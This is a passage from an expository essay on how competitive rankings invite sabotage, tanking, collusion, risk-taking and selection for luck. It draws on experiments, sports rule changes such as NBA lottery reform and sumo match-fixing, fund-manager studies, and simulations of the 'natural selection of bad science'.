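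Students mainly targeted whoever was immediately above them, so the student in third place attacked the one in second. This differs from the prediction about the ablest because students seem to have cared about each step up the ranking, not just first place. They also used sabotage to break ties, and used more of it after somebody had sabotaged them, although they could not know whether they were retaliating against the right person. They were less willing to sabotage students from their own school but more willing to buy points to get ahead of them.

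People who paid to change the ranking tended to work harder in the next period, so wanting to be ahead seems to encourage both work and sabotage. An organisation that uses rankings to motivate its most competitive people may therefore get more work and more sabotage from them.

In *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons*, Nieboer (2022) repeated part of this experiment with 477 people in London, who could buy points for themselves but not take them from others. At least half bought points, although a better rank again earned them nothing. They spent twice as much when they had to decide before seeing how the others had done. Charness and colleagues found that such uncertainty had no clear effect on sabotage, but their students still knew each rival's score to within two points.

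### Three points for a win

Sport offers evidence from professionals with much more at stake, and referees record many of the offences. In 1995 Spain's top football league began awarding three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one. England had made the same change in 1981. The aim was to encourage attacking play. When the scores are level, a winning goal now brings two extra points instead of one, so both teams have more reason to attack. But a team one goal ahead now loses two points instead of one if it concedes an equaliser, so it has more reason to protect its lead, by fouling if necessary.

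In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005) compared how Spanish football teams changed in the league, where incentives had changed, with how the same teams changed in a competition where incentives had not. They found more attacking effort but also substantially more sabotage, and no net change in scoring. Teams that were ahead used more defenders and scored fewer goals. strategy+business' *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science* reports that fouls and yellow cards (formal warnings from the referee) increased. Attendance also fell.

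del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, object that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared the 1994–95 season with 1998–99, when a new rule made tackles from behind punishable by a red card, which sends a player off. If the new rule applied in both competitions, the comparison between them should remove much of its effect. del Corral and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the seasons immediately before and after the points change. Red cards for teams in the lead rose from 0.07 to 0.13 per match, while those for teams that were behind fell from 0.20 to 0.16. The points system would lead one to expect an increase among leading teams in particular, but two seasons of one league provide few red cards to count.

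The rule looks more successful in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (Moschini, 2008), which used results from 35 countries over 30 years. It found a statistically significant increase in expected goals and a fall in the share of draws.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compare the same teams in another competition, which helps rule out changes in the teams themselves, such as better defenders. But they study goals in only one league. With 380 matches a season and about two and a half goals a match, chance alone can easily move the average by 0.2 goals between seasons, so a modest increase could go unnoticed. Moschini's data can reveal a smaller average effect. Countries also adopted the rule at different times, which helps separate its effect from worldwide trends in the game.

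An average over 35 countries may also hide differences between them. In studies that del Corral and colleagues summarise, favourites in Portugal scored more after the rule change while underdogs scored less, and average goals per match in England did not change. Moschini's results cover goals and draws but not fouls, so they do not contradict the finding on sabotage. The rule may well have raised scoring in many leagues while making play dirtier in Spain.

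Weaker teams seem to foul more. Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, argue that good play benefits the stronger team more, so the weaker one has more reason to foul. In German professional football, they found that favourites won more tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls. However, according to *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, favourites who are losing badly are more willing than losing underdogs to play unfairly. The state of the contest may therefore be a better predictor of who sabotages than ability is.

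### The free warning in judo

Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the reward for winning, while a change in the rules of judo reduced the penalty for sabotage. Referees give a penalty called a *shido* for minor offences such as kicking an opponent's hand away to break a grip. A fighter's first shido used to give the opponent the lowest score, a *koka*. In 2009 the International Judo Federation abolished the koka, so the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. Further penalties were as severe as before, and a fourth still lost the fight.

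Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared all 1,422 fights at the judo World Championships of 2007 and 2009, before and after a fighter's first penalty became free. The average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. The share of fighters with two or more tripled from 10 to 30 per cent, even though only the first was free. Fighters also received their first penalty about half a minute earlier, perhaps because they had less reason to save it for an emergency. Penalties decided 17.3 per cent of fights in 2009, up from 10.6 per cent in 2007. Spectators at a later tournament clearly preferred fights won by attacking.

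Penalties had been falling before 2007, so the rise was not part of a longer trend. The rise could partly reflect a change in refereeing, because referees may be quicker to give a free warning than a penalty that could decide the fight.

Fighters also received more penalties against higher-ranked opponents, which Balafoutas and colleagues interpret as sabotage of abler rivals. But a judo fighter has only one opponent, so he cannot choose a target as Ann could. Referees also give a shido for being too defensive or failing to engage, and an outclassed fighter may do both because he cannot get an attack started. The envelope experiment is better evidence that people target abler rivals, because each student judged seven rivals and the more productive ones lost more.

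### What 45 experiments on competition found

Each of these experiments used one task and one way of competing, and a different design might have produced a different result. To measure how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023, *Competition and moral behavior*) asked research teams around the world to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people, about 400 in each. They assigned people to designs at random, so differences between designs could not be due to different kinds of participants.

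On average, people behaved slightly worse under competition, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the control condition about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The true effect also varied considerably between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that the result of a single experiment chosen at random from the 45 could be expected to fall anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308, so two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether competition makes people behave better or worse.

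The result is a good reason not to generalize about competition and morality from one experiment, but it does not directly test the incentive for sabotage. Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception and 18 measured generosity or donations to charity. People sabotage rivals to improve their own chance of winning, but in 19 designs behaving badly did not improve it. One design resembled the French experiment, with groups of four, a coding task and medals for rank. Participants could then pay a small amount to raise or lower the others' earnings. But lowering a rival's earnings did not change their rank, so the design tested how people treat rivals after a contest, not whether they sabotage them during it.

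Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence that competition had a stronger effect in designs where bad behaviour helped people win. This counts a little against the incentive argument, but they warn that they had limited statistical power to detect a difference.

Student experiments can show that some people will sabotage others for rank alone, and that the possibility of sabotage can reduce effort. They are much less useful for estimating how common sabotage is at work. The French students could lower a stranger's score for five cents, with no risk of punishment, and then move to a new group. Charness and colleagues limit their conclusions to highly educated people, but they expect more sabotage when the stakes are higher. That is uncertain, because an employee may lose her job if caught and has to keep working with her victim. When Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had the same people compete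 repeatedly, participants sabotaged each other less often than when they faced new opponents, but those who did it did more of it.

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems, but they cannot easily isolate sabotage or its cause. In a French government survey of almost 50,000 people, cited by Charness and colleagues, 17 per cent said they had experienced unethical behaviour at work. That category includes much besides sabotage, and the figure does not measure how often competition for rank caused the behaviour.

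## Prize rules that reward losing, collusion and gambling

Ann and Ben may work, game the score or sabotage each other, but both want to win, because the winner gets a better reward. Organisers of larger contests have to set a reward for every place, and their rules can distort a contest even when nobody tampers with the scores. If a lower place brings a better reward than a higher one, a contestant does best by finishing lower.

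### Losing for a better draft pick

Teams in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. The league gives its weakest teams the best chance of choosing early, to spread talent and keep games competitive. It judges weakness by a team's record of wins and losses. A team can game this measure by losing on purpose, known as *tanking*, to improve its chance of an early pick.

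Tanking mainly tempts teams that can no longer reach the playoffs, because other teams still have a playoff place to win. Taylor and Trogdon's *Losing to win* (2002) compared three NBA seasons with different draft rules. In 1983–84 a worse record brought an earlier pick. In 1984–85 all seven teams outside the playoffs had the same chance of the first pick, and by 1989–90 the worst teams again had the best chance. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* gives figures from an early version of the study, which allowed for home advantage and the quality of both teams. Once eliminated, teams in 1983–84 were about two and a half times as likely to lose as playoff-bound teams. In 1984–85 the difference was not statistically significant, and in 1989–90 eliminated teams were again more than twice as likely to lose. These multiples must refer to odds, because multiplying a 50 per cent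 chance of losing by two and a half would give more than 100 per cent. Multiplying the odds instead raises that chance to about 71 per cent.

Eliminated teams might also lose because they have nothing left to play for. *Contest Incentives in European Football* (Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing, 2012) studied 31,746 matches in ten countries, where clubs have no draft, and still found less effort when little was at stake. But eliminated NBA teams had as little to play for in 1984–85, and they did not lose noticeably more often. This suggests that the draft explains the losing, though one season is weak evidence. Evidence from other sports is mixed, since the same paper cites a study of Australian football that found no response to a similar incentive. Basketball may be unusual because, as CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery* points out, a single superstar can transform a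 team.

### Four decades of lottery reform

The NBA introduced its draft lottery after the Houston Rockets lost 17 of their last 22 games in 1983–84 and then won the coin toss for the first pick. The league has changed the odds many times since. The table leaves out small adjustments for new teams.

| Drafts | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Best lottery team's chance | Latest pick the worst team could get |
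|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 7th |
| 1987–89 | 14.3%, later 11.1% | 14.3%, later 11.1% | 4th |
| 1990–93 | 16.7% | 1.5% | 4th |
| 1994–2018 | 25% | 0.5% | 4th |
| 2019–26 | 14% | 0.5% | 5th |
| 2027–29 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 12th |

Equal odds gave the worst team no more help than one that had just missed the playoffs, so the league shifted the odds back towards the worst teams. It shifted them further after 1993, when the Orlando Magic, who had won half their games, got the first pick for the second year running with one lottery ball out of 66. Tanking seemed tolerable until 2013, when the Philadelphia 76ers traded away good players and planned to lose for several years. CBS Sports suggests that earlier owners could not have afforded this because they depended on ticket sales, whereas by 2013 television contracts brought in money however badly a team played.

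The league responded by flattening the odds from 2019. A team's incentive to tank depends on how much dropping one place improves its chance of the first pick. The change weakened that incentive at the bottom of the standings but strengthened it in the middle. Finishing last instead of second to last had added 5.1 percentage points to the chance of the first pick and now added nothing, while finishing ninth from bottom instead of tenth added 1.5 points, up from 0.6.

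Schmidt (2024), in *On the Incentive Structure of Tournaments*, infers effort from how teams used their players and finds that teams in contention to win the lottery reduced their effort in 2017–18 but not in 2018–19, the first season under the flatter odds. But CBS Sports blames the same reform for some of the worst tanking in the league's history. According to WTOP News' *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026), five teams won fewer than 18 per cent of their games after the mid-season break in 2025–26, more teams than in any earlier season. The league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for keeping two leading players out of the fourth quarter of two games, one of which the Jazz won.

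Schmidt's result and the later tanking may both be real. His data cover only the first season of the new odds, and draft picks have since become more valuable because the league made it easier for players to extend their contracts, which left fewer stars available to other teams. In the tournament model, the flatter odds reduced how much losing a game improved a team's chance of winning the prize, but the prize *W* increased.

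### The 2026 rules

In May 2026 the team owners voted 29 to 1 to penalise the very worst teams in the lottery for the next three drafts. The draw has 37 balls and now includes teams from the *play-in*, a short qualifying round for the last playoff places. Of the ten teams that miss both the playoffs and the play-in, the three worst get two balls each, a 5.4 per cent chance of the first pick, and the other seven get three each, an 8.1 per cent chance. A team near the bottom therefore gains by winning its way out of the last three places. NBC Sports' *NBA owners overwhelmingly approve new ‘3-2-1' lottery reform/anti-tanking proposal* (2026) adds that the commissioner can fine teams up to $10 million for tanking or take away their lottery balls or picks.

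The incentive to lose has moved up the table. In each of the league's two conferences, the teams in ninth and tenth place enter the play-in and get two balls each, but the team in eleventh gets three. A team that slips from tenth to eleventh raises its chance of the first pick by half but gives up an outside chance of reaching the playoffs. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, thinks this is now the main tanking risk. CBS Sports pointed out a similar problem with the play-in game between seventh and eighth place when the plan was still a proposal. The loser gets a ball and a second chance to qualify, while the winner gets no ball and will probably lose in the first round.

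Engelmann (2026), in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, wrote in December that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years, though eleventh was now the best place to finish. But the first season was only a few weeks old, and the pressure to tank usually grows towards the end. Some teams were also losing without trying to. Two weeks in, five had won only one game. CBS Sports' *NBA relegation zone predictions* (2026) notes that injuries and poor management will always produce a few very bad teams, and that the new odds make it harder for them to rebuild. The league has made the draft less helpful to bad teams in order to keep teams trying to win.

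The league could not have avoided this choice by setting different odds. *A No-Tanking Draft Allocation Policy* proves that if a lottery uses only the final standings and treats the teams outside the playoffs unequally, some team will have a reason to lose. Even with equal treatment, a team that would barely qualify for the playoffs and has no hope of the title may prefer to miss them. Bob Ferry, the general manager of the Washington Bullets, foresaw this problem when the league announced its first lottery. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026) notes that it is most likely when the year's new players are exceptionally good. The paper proposes a way to get teams to reveal when that is the case, and would then admit enough playoff teams to the lottery to remove the incentive to miss the playoffs.

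The league could also base draft positions on something other than a single season's final standings. Scientific American describes a proposal by the researchers Munro and Banchio to use teams' records at an earlier date, while most teams are still chasing the playoffs. NBA officials worry that some teams would then tank from the first day of the season. The WNBA combines two seasons' results, so one bad season improves a team's draft position less. Flatter odds seem to have reduced tanking by the worst teams in 1984–85 and again in 2018–19, but no version of the lottery so far has both removed the incentive to lose and given the weakest teams much extra help.

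### When a team has to lose to qualify

The rules of a qualifying competition can unintentionally reward losing. *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) shows how this happens when teams can qualify for the same event through more than one tournament.

Qualification rules can reward a team for losing. Suppose four teams, A, B, C and D, all play each other once in each of two tournaments, with three points for a win and one for a draw. The winner of each tournament qualifies for an international event. If one team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in Tournament 1. In Tournament 1, A finished first and B second. In Tournament 2, only A's match against B remains. C has finished with 5 points, A has 4 and B has 1. If B loses, A finishes with 7 points and has won both tournaments, so B gets the spare place. If B wins, C wins Tournament 2, so A and C qualify and B does not.

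A different rule for the spare place would remove the reward for losing in this example but create one in another. Dagaev and Sonin prove this for two or more such tournaments, as long as there are at least four teams and more teams than places. They assume only that a team with a better record of wins and draws always ranks higher.

In the proof, Tournament 1 is the tournament that would receive a single spare place. Team Y takes the last qualifying place in it, with team X just below. Y also takes the last qualifying place in Tournament 2, narrowly ahead of Z, while X loses to Y and finishes bottom. Because Y has qualified twice, X gets the spare place from Tournament 1. If X had beaten Y, Z would have overtaken Y and taken the place in Tournament 2, leaving no spare place for X. Dagaev and Sonin fill all the other places with teams that qualify only once, so X cannot qualify through another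 vacancy. If the organisers change who gets the spare place, the same argument works with the tournaments relabelled.

The proof shows that such a situation can always occur, but Dagaev and Sonin accept that it will be rare. One nearly arose in Russia in May 2012. Lokomotiv Moscow were sixth in the football league with one match left, against Spartak Moscow. The top two teams would enter the Champions League, Europe's richest club competition, and the next three would enter the less valuable Europa League, along with the winner of the Russian Cup. If the cup winner also finished in the top two, the losing cup finalist took its Europa League place. If the cup winner finished third to fifth, the sixth team in the league took the place.

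Lokomotiv could have gained a Europa League place by losing if Dynamo Moscow had beaten Rubin Kazan in the cup final and a few other results had gone the right way. Lokomotiv would have finished sixth whatever their result. If they had won or drawn, Dynamo would have finished second and Rubin would have taken the place. If they had lost, Spartak would have overtaken Dynamo, and the place would have passed to Lokomotiv. Rubin won the final, so Lokomotiv never faced the choice.

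Giving every spare place to the next team in the league removes this incentive when the other qualifying tournament is a knockout cup. Losing league matches can then only lower a team's position, and no team can gain a place by helping another up the table. UEFA, the European football association, stopped passing spare places to losing cup finalists from the 2015–16 season.

American college basketball can give strong teams a similar, financial reason to lose. Each conference, or regional league, sends the winner of its knockout tournament to the national championship, and other teams qualify on their season's record. If a strong team is already sure of a place, the conference gains an extra entrant when its tournament is won by a team that would not otherwise qualify. Each game a team played in the 2010 championship earned its conference about $1.3 million over six years, which the conference's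 members shared. Feddersen and colleagues cite a study by Balsdon, Fong and Thayer that found that the stronger teams tried less hard in these conference tournaments, although they may also have been resting their players.

### Badminton at the 2012 Olympics

A single tournament can reward losing if a lower place brings an easier opponent. For the 2012 London Olympics, badminton's organisers added a group stage before the knockout rounds and fixed in advance where each group's first and second pairs would enter the knockout draw. On the last day of group matches in the women's doubles, four pairs that had already qualified tried to lose. The top seeds, from China, wanted to finish second to avoid meeting the other Chinese pair before the final. Their South Korean opponents didn't want to win either, and both sides hit serves into the net while the crowd booed. Another South Korean pair and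 an Indonesian pair then played a similar match, whose winner would face the Chinese top seeds next.

The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match", among other charges. The players could fairly have answered that they were trying to win the tournament. The organisers wanted the group matches to be real contests but had made some of them worth losing. The federation later introduced a fresh draw for the pairs that finish second in their groups, so a pair that loses on purpose no longer knows whom it will meet. This weakens the incentive to lose but may not remove it, because a pair that wants to avoid the group winner's next opponents might still prefer the draw.

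In the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a goal in extra time ended the match and counted double. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals to advance and were leading 2–1 near the end, so they scored an own goal to force extra time. Grenada, who would have advanced with a one-goal defeat, then tried to score in either net while Barbados defended both. Barbados scored in extra time and advanced. Under ordinary extra-time rules, with each goal worth one, they would have had no reason to score against themselves.

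### The eighth win in sumo

In sumo, the large reward for one particular win causes trouble. Wrestlers in the top two divisions fight 15 bouts in a tournament. Those who win at least eight normally rise in the official ranking, which determines their pay and status, and those who win seven or fewer fall. In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), the economists Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt found that the eighth win moved a wrestler up by about 11 places, compared with about three for a typical win. A wrestler with seven wins and one bout left therefore has far more at stake in that bout than most wrestlers do.

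If his opponent already has eight wins, the bout is worth about 11 places to him and three to his opponent. Both can then gain if the opponent lets him win in return for money or a favour. Neither could gain from such a deal if the bout mattered equally to both.

If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 per cent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. Duggan and Levitt studied about 32,000 bouts between 1989 and 2000 and found that around 12 per cent of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26 per cent with eight. The excess of eight-win finishes alone does not prove cheating, because a wrestler who badly needs to win may fight harder.

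The next bout between the same two wrestlers helps separate collusion from extra effort. If a wrestler got his eighth win by trying harder, the next result should reflect the two men's abilities, but if he arranged the win, he might lose the next bout to repay the favour. Wrestlers who had won when they needed an eighth victory did worse than expected the next time they met the same opponent, then returned to normal. Extra effort doesn't explain this, or why the surplus of wins disappeared when the media were paying attention to match-fixing, since an eighth win was just as valuable then. Feddersen and colleagues report that a follow-up by Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) confirmed the findings.

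Direct evidence came in 2011, when Japanese police found text messages on wrestlers' phones arranging the results of bouts. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament and forced around twenty wrestlers out of the sport. Rigged bouts had cheated the spectators and made the ranking a worse guide to who was the better wrestler. Punishment makes a deal riskier, but the association has kept the rule that makes the eighth win so valuable. It could remove most of the reason to trade wins by making every win count equally towards a wrestler's rank, though the last day would then be less exciting. Pairing wrestlers who both have seven wins would also help, because both would need the win.

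### Taking risks to catch up

A contestant who wants to win may still make choices that are bad for everyone else if only the top places earn a prize. Suppose a fund manager is one percentage point behind a rival late in the year, and the fund that finishes ahead will attract new investors. If the final gap follows a bell curve centred on her current deficit, with a standard deviation of 1 point, she has a 16 per cent chance of overtaking him. If she buys riskier shares and the standard deviation rises to 2 points, her chance rises to 31 per cent, although her expected return hasn't changed.

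She would even accept a lower average return for the extra risk. If the riskier shares return half a point less on average, she expects to finish 1.5 points behind, with a standard deviation of 2, and she still wins 23 per cent of the time. Her chance falls back to 16 per cent only when they return a full point less. Her rival wants to keep the gap steady, and he can do that by buying the same shares as she does.

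Ice hockey teams take this kind of gamble when they are a goal down near the end and replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. They will probably concede again, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. A fund's investors, however, lose more when the fund falls further behind. They want a good return for the risk they bear, while the manager wants to rank near the top. Her fee is usually a percentage of the money she manages, and investors tend to add much more money to the best performers than they withdraw from the worst, so she loses less in a bad year than she gains in a good one.

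Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They compared how much each fund's monthly returns varied before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their variability more than funds that were ahead. The difference grew over the period, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. One would expect this if managers were competing for new money.

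Jeffrey Busse challenged this result in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001). A standard deviation estimated from half a year's six monthly returns is typically wrong by about 30 per cent. With some 125 daily returns, the error is closer to 6 per cent. When Busse used daily returns, losing funds no longer appeared to increase their risk. Random error alone would have blurred such a pattern without creating one, but he also found a bias. One day's share return can partly carry over to the next, which makes monthly returns vary more than daily ones would suggest. Changes in this carry-over during the year can look like changes in the risks managers chose.

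Busse's data are better suited to the question, so the 1996 study is weak evidence that losing managers generally gamble. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that a manager who is behind also has to think about being fired. They found that losing managers cut their risk relative to the leaders when their jobs were in danger, and raised it when their jobs were safer and new money mattered more. These responses could offset each other, so an average over many years could show little change even if managers responded strongly to their position.

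American law has dealt with part of the incentive to gamble. Since 1970, a mutual fund that pays its adviser more for beating an index has had to cut the fee just as steeply when the fund falls short, so the fee alone gives the adviser no reason to gamble. But few funds use such fees, and the law does not affect how investors move their money in response to a ranking.

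## How ranking selects for luck and inflated scores without intent

A fund manager can top the year's ranking without gambling or trying to game it. If several hundred managers all invest steadily, some will still have a lucky year, and whoever comes first has probably been luckier than most. Investors who move their money to the winner will therefore tend to be disappointed. Choosing the highest score favours anything that raises scores, including skill, luck and bad habits that nobody has noticed.

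### The top scorer of 100

Suppose 100 candidates take a test. Each candidate's score *s* is her quality *q* plus an error unrelated to her quality, such as a lucky choice of questions. Measure everything from the average, so that an average candidate has *q* = 0. If quality and error both follow bell curves, a candidate with score *s* has an expected quality of λ*s*, where λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

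λ = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If both variances are 1, λ is 0.5. The highest of 100 scores averages about 3.55, so on average the winner's quality is 1.77 and the other half of her score is luck. The best candidate's quality averages 2.51, but she often doesn't win.

Gaming adds to the error if some candidates do more of it than others, even by accident. A pupil whose school happens to teach from past papers gains points without trying to game anything. If such differences raise the error variance to 3, λ falls to 0.25. The winning score rises to about 5, but the winner's expected quality falls to 1.25. That is still much better than the zero expected from choosing at random.

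A larger field brings a better winner but also a luckier one. With both variances at 1 again, the averages are:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Best candidate's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Repeated selection makes luck more important. Suppose a university admits the top 15 per cent of applicants and then ranks them on a second test that is just as noisy. The admitted students are better on average than the whole applicant pool, but also more alike. The variance of quality among them is about 0.6, so λ drops from 0.5 to 0.37. The organisation theorist James March applied this argument to senior careers in 1977. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reports that data on Wisconsin school superintendents largely fitted it, since the chances of promotion or dismissal did not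 seem to vary between people.

The correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee gives a rough estimate of λ in the workplace, and equals λ if their errors are independent. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* puts this correlation for contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, at 0.56 for ratings collected only for research and 0.36 for ratings used in personnel decisions. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the top-rated person's expected quality is √λ times the best candidate's, so a firm that picked that person would get 75 per cent of the best available quality with the research ratings and 60 per cent with the others. The two kinds of rating come from different studies, so something other than the stakes may explain the gap. Prejudices that supervisors share also raise the correlation, in which case the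 true λ is lower.

### When the runner-up is the better choice

Selection by score beats a random draw in these examples because the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for everyone. Suppose instead that one candidate in 50 gets a windfall so big that it swamps any difference in quality. In a group of 100, somebody gets one 87 per cent of the time. If only one person does, she wins, and her quality is no better on average than that of a name drawn from a hat. (Extreme errors of this kind also matter for AI systems optimised on a proxy.)

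The winner can even have a lower underlying average than a competitor picked at random if weaker competitors' results vary more. Suppose 50 steady firms have results that average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 volatile firms have results that average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The best steady firm scores about 3.2 and the best volatile firm about 6.7, so a volatile firm nearly always comes first. The winner's underlying average is therefore usually 0, while the mean across all 100 firms is 0.5. March described this effect in 1991. As the number of competitors grows, variability matters more relative to average performance.

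Early luck can also lead to further success, as when a song gets played because it is already popular. In a 2012 model, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found that when this happens, the very top performers may owe so much to luck that those just below them are better on average. Liu and Tsay describe a similar pattern in an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit typically reached only 40th to 45th place with their next single. Acts that had reached 22nd to 30th place had the best prospects for their next single. Chart position is a proxy for musical quality, so the figures show which successes were repeatable, not which musicians were good.

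### Laboratories that inherit careless methods

Selection can also spread bad methods when the winners train the next generation. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete by publishing. None of them cheats, and none changes its methods in response to incentives. Each lab has a *power*, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and a level of *effort* from 1 to 100, which stands for how carefully it works. Careful labs work more slowly but have fewer false positives. The false-positive rate is

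power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

In each round, a lab may test a new hypothesis, and one hypothesis in ten is true. Labs publish only positive results. Then the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes, and the most successful of another random ten founds a new lab, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

The model's formulas give the following output per 100 rounds for labs with a power of 0.8.

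| Effort | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless lab in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries because it runs more studies, but readers can't tell them from the 60 false ones.

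Smaldino and McElreath started every lab at an effort of 75 and ran the model for a million rounds. With power fixed, effort fell and false findings came to dominate. With effort fixed and power free to change, the labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true. Standards fell because careless labs left more successors, without any lab deciding to lower them.

Replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still fell to its minimum eventually, even when Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies replications and a lab lost 100 times the value of a paper if another lab failed to replicate its result. In a simpler version without inheritance, replication could make careful labs more successful on average, but a few careless labs avoided being caught and had the highest totals. In the full model, each new lab copies the highest-scoring of ten labs, so carelessness can spread even when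 careful labs do better on average.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main results, but not one about replication. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that labs free to choose how often to replicate would slowly come to do so about 8 per cent of the time. Their program had ignored each lab's own replication rate, so the rise was an artefact. In the corrected model, replication first takes over almost completely, because a careful lab's new hypothesis produces a publishable result only one time in eight, whereas a replication is always publishable and worth half as much as a new result. Once effort has fallen far enough, more than half of new hypotheses produce a publishable result, so testing them is worth more on average than replicating, and labs return to it.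 Smaldino and McElreath (2023) accepted the error in a correction to the original paper but kept their conclusions, since effort collapses in both versions of the model.

### Labs that choose better hypotheses

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a careful lab is no better than a careless one at choosing what to test. Stewart and Plotkin (2020) changed this assumption in *The natural selection of good science*. In their simulations, a lab that makes no effort picks a true hypothesis 1 per cent of the time, and effort can raise this to as much as 25 per cent. Effort rose over the generations, and false positives stayed rare. A lab that cut corners tested hypotheses that were less likely to be true, so it had fewer positive results to publish.

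Standards still collapsed when every lab got good hypotheses without effort, with 25 per cent of them true. The careless outcome also remains stable in Stewart and Plotkin's model, so a field that starts with low enough standards will keep them. Without replication, the good outcome also requires that the most careful labs can get their false-positive rate down to about 8 per cent.

Which model is more accurate depends on how much careful thought about theory improves a lab's guesses, which probably varies between fields. In both models, low standards can sustain themselves without any dishonesty.

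### Sixty years of underpowered studies

All these results about labs come from equations and simulations. Smaldino and McElreath also gathered field evidence from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. Power had not improved over time, although methodologists had called for larger samples since 1962. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a separate model by Higginson and Munafò, in which researchers do best for their careers by running small studies with 10 to 40 per cent power, a range that includes the observed average.

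The assumption that negative results rarely appear in print also has some support. Some journals now accept papers based on the research plan, before anyone knows the results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites a study that found far more negative results among these papers than in the general literature. Researchers who choose this route may test riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

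Statistical power has stayed flat, but this is weaker evidence for selection than it looks. Small samples cost less, and researchers could also keep using them out of habit or poor training. A study with little power to detect a small effect may have ample power to detect the large effect it was designed to find. The model also predicts that power will keep declining, which the record doesn't show. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) argues that the sample sizes better fit an outcome in which methods become worse up to a point and then stay there.

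### Why the drift can stop part-way

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, developed a model that produces such an outcome. Its 100 agents could be scientists, doctors or firms. Each has a way of working, or *practice*, that points somewhere between the proxy and the purpose. In the main version, the proxy and the purpose are 45 degrees apart. Ten units of effort aimed straight at the proxy add 10 to the score and about 7 to the purpose. Aimed straight at the purpose, the same effort adds about 7 to the score and 10 to the purpose. Effort aimed halfway between them adds about 9 to each.

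Agents choose how hard to work. They want to stay above a cut-off in the ranking, dislike effort, and care somewhat about the purpose itself. Those below the cut-off risk losing their place to a newcomer, who copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner with a small random change.

If agents don't care about the purpose, practices drift all the way to the proxy, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's model. The drift stops part-way when agents care moderately, because those whose work does little for the purpose get less satisfaction from it and so put in less effort. They tend to fall below the cut-off, even though each unit of their effort adds more to the score.

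The drift stops at a point that depends on how closely the proxy matches the purpose and how much agents care about the purpose. Tougher competition makes practices reach that point sooner but doesn't move it. It also makes agents unhappier, and beyond a moderate level it reduces their effort because more of them give up. Agents stayed about twice as far from pure pursuit of the score when Braganza let them choose practices as well as inherit them.

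The result held in more than 100 further runs with different settings, but it comes from a simulation and depends on a particular view of motivation. Someone who cares only about winning might work just as hard at something useless. All the agents also care about the purpose equally, and newcomers inherit practices but not values. The model therefore can't show whether competition would gradually replace people who care about the purpose with people who don't, which would remove the restraint that caring provides.

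### Copying the leaders

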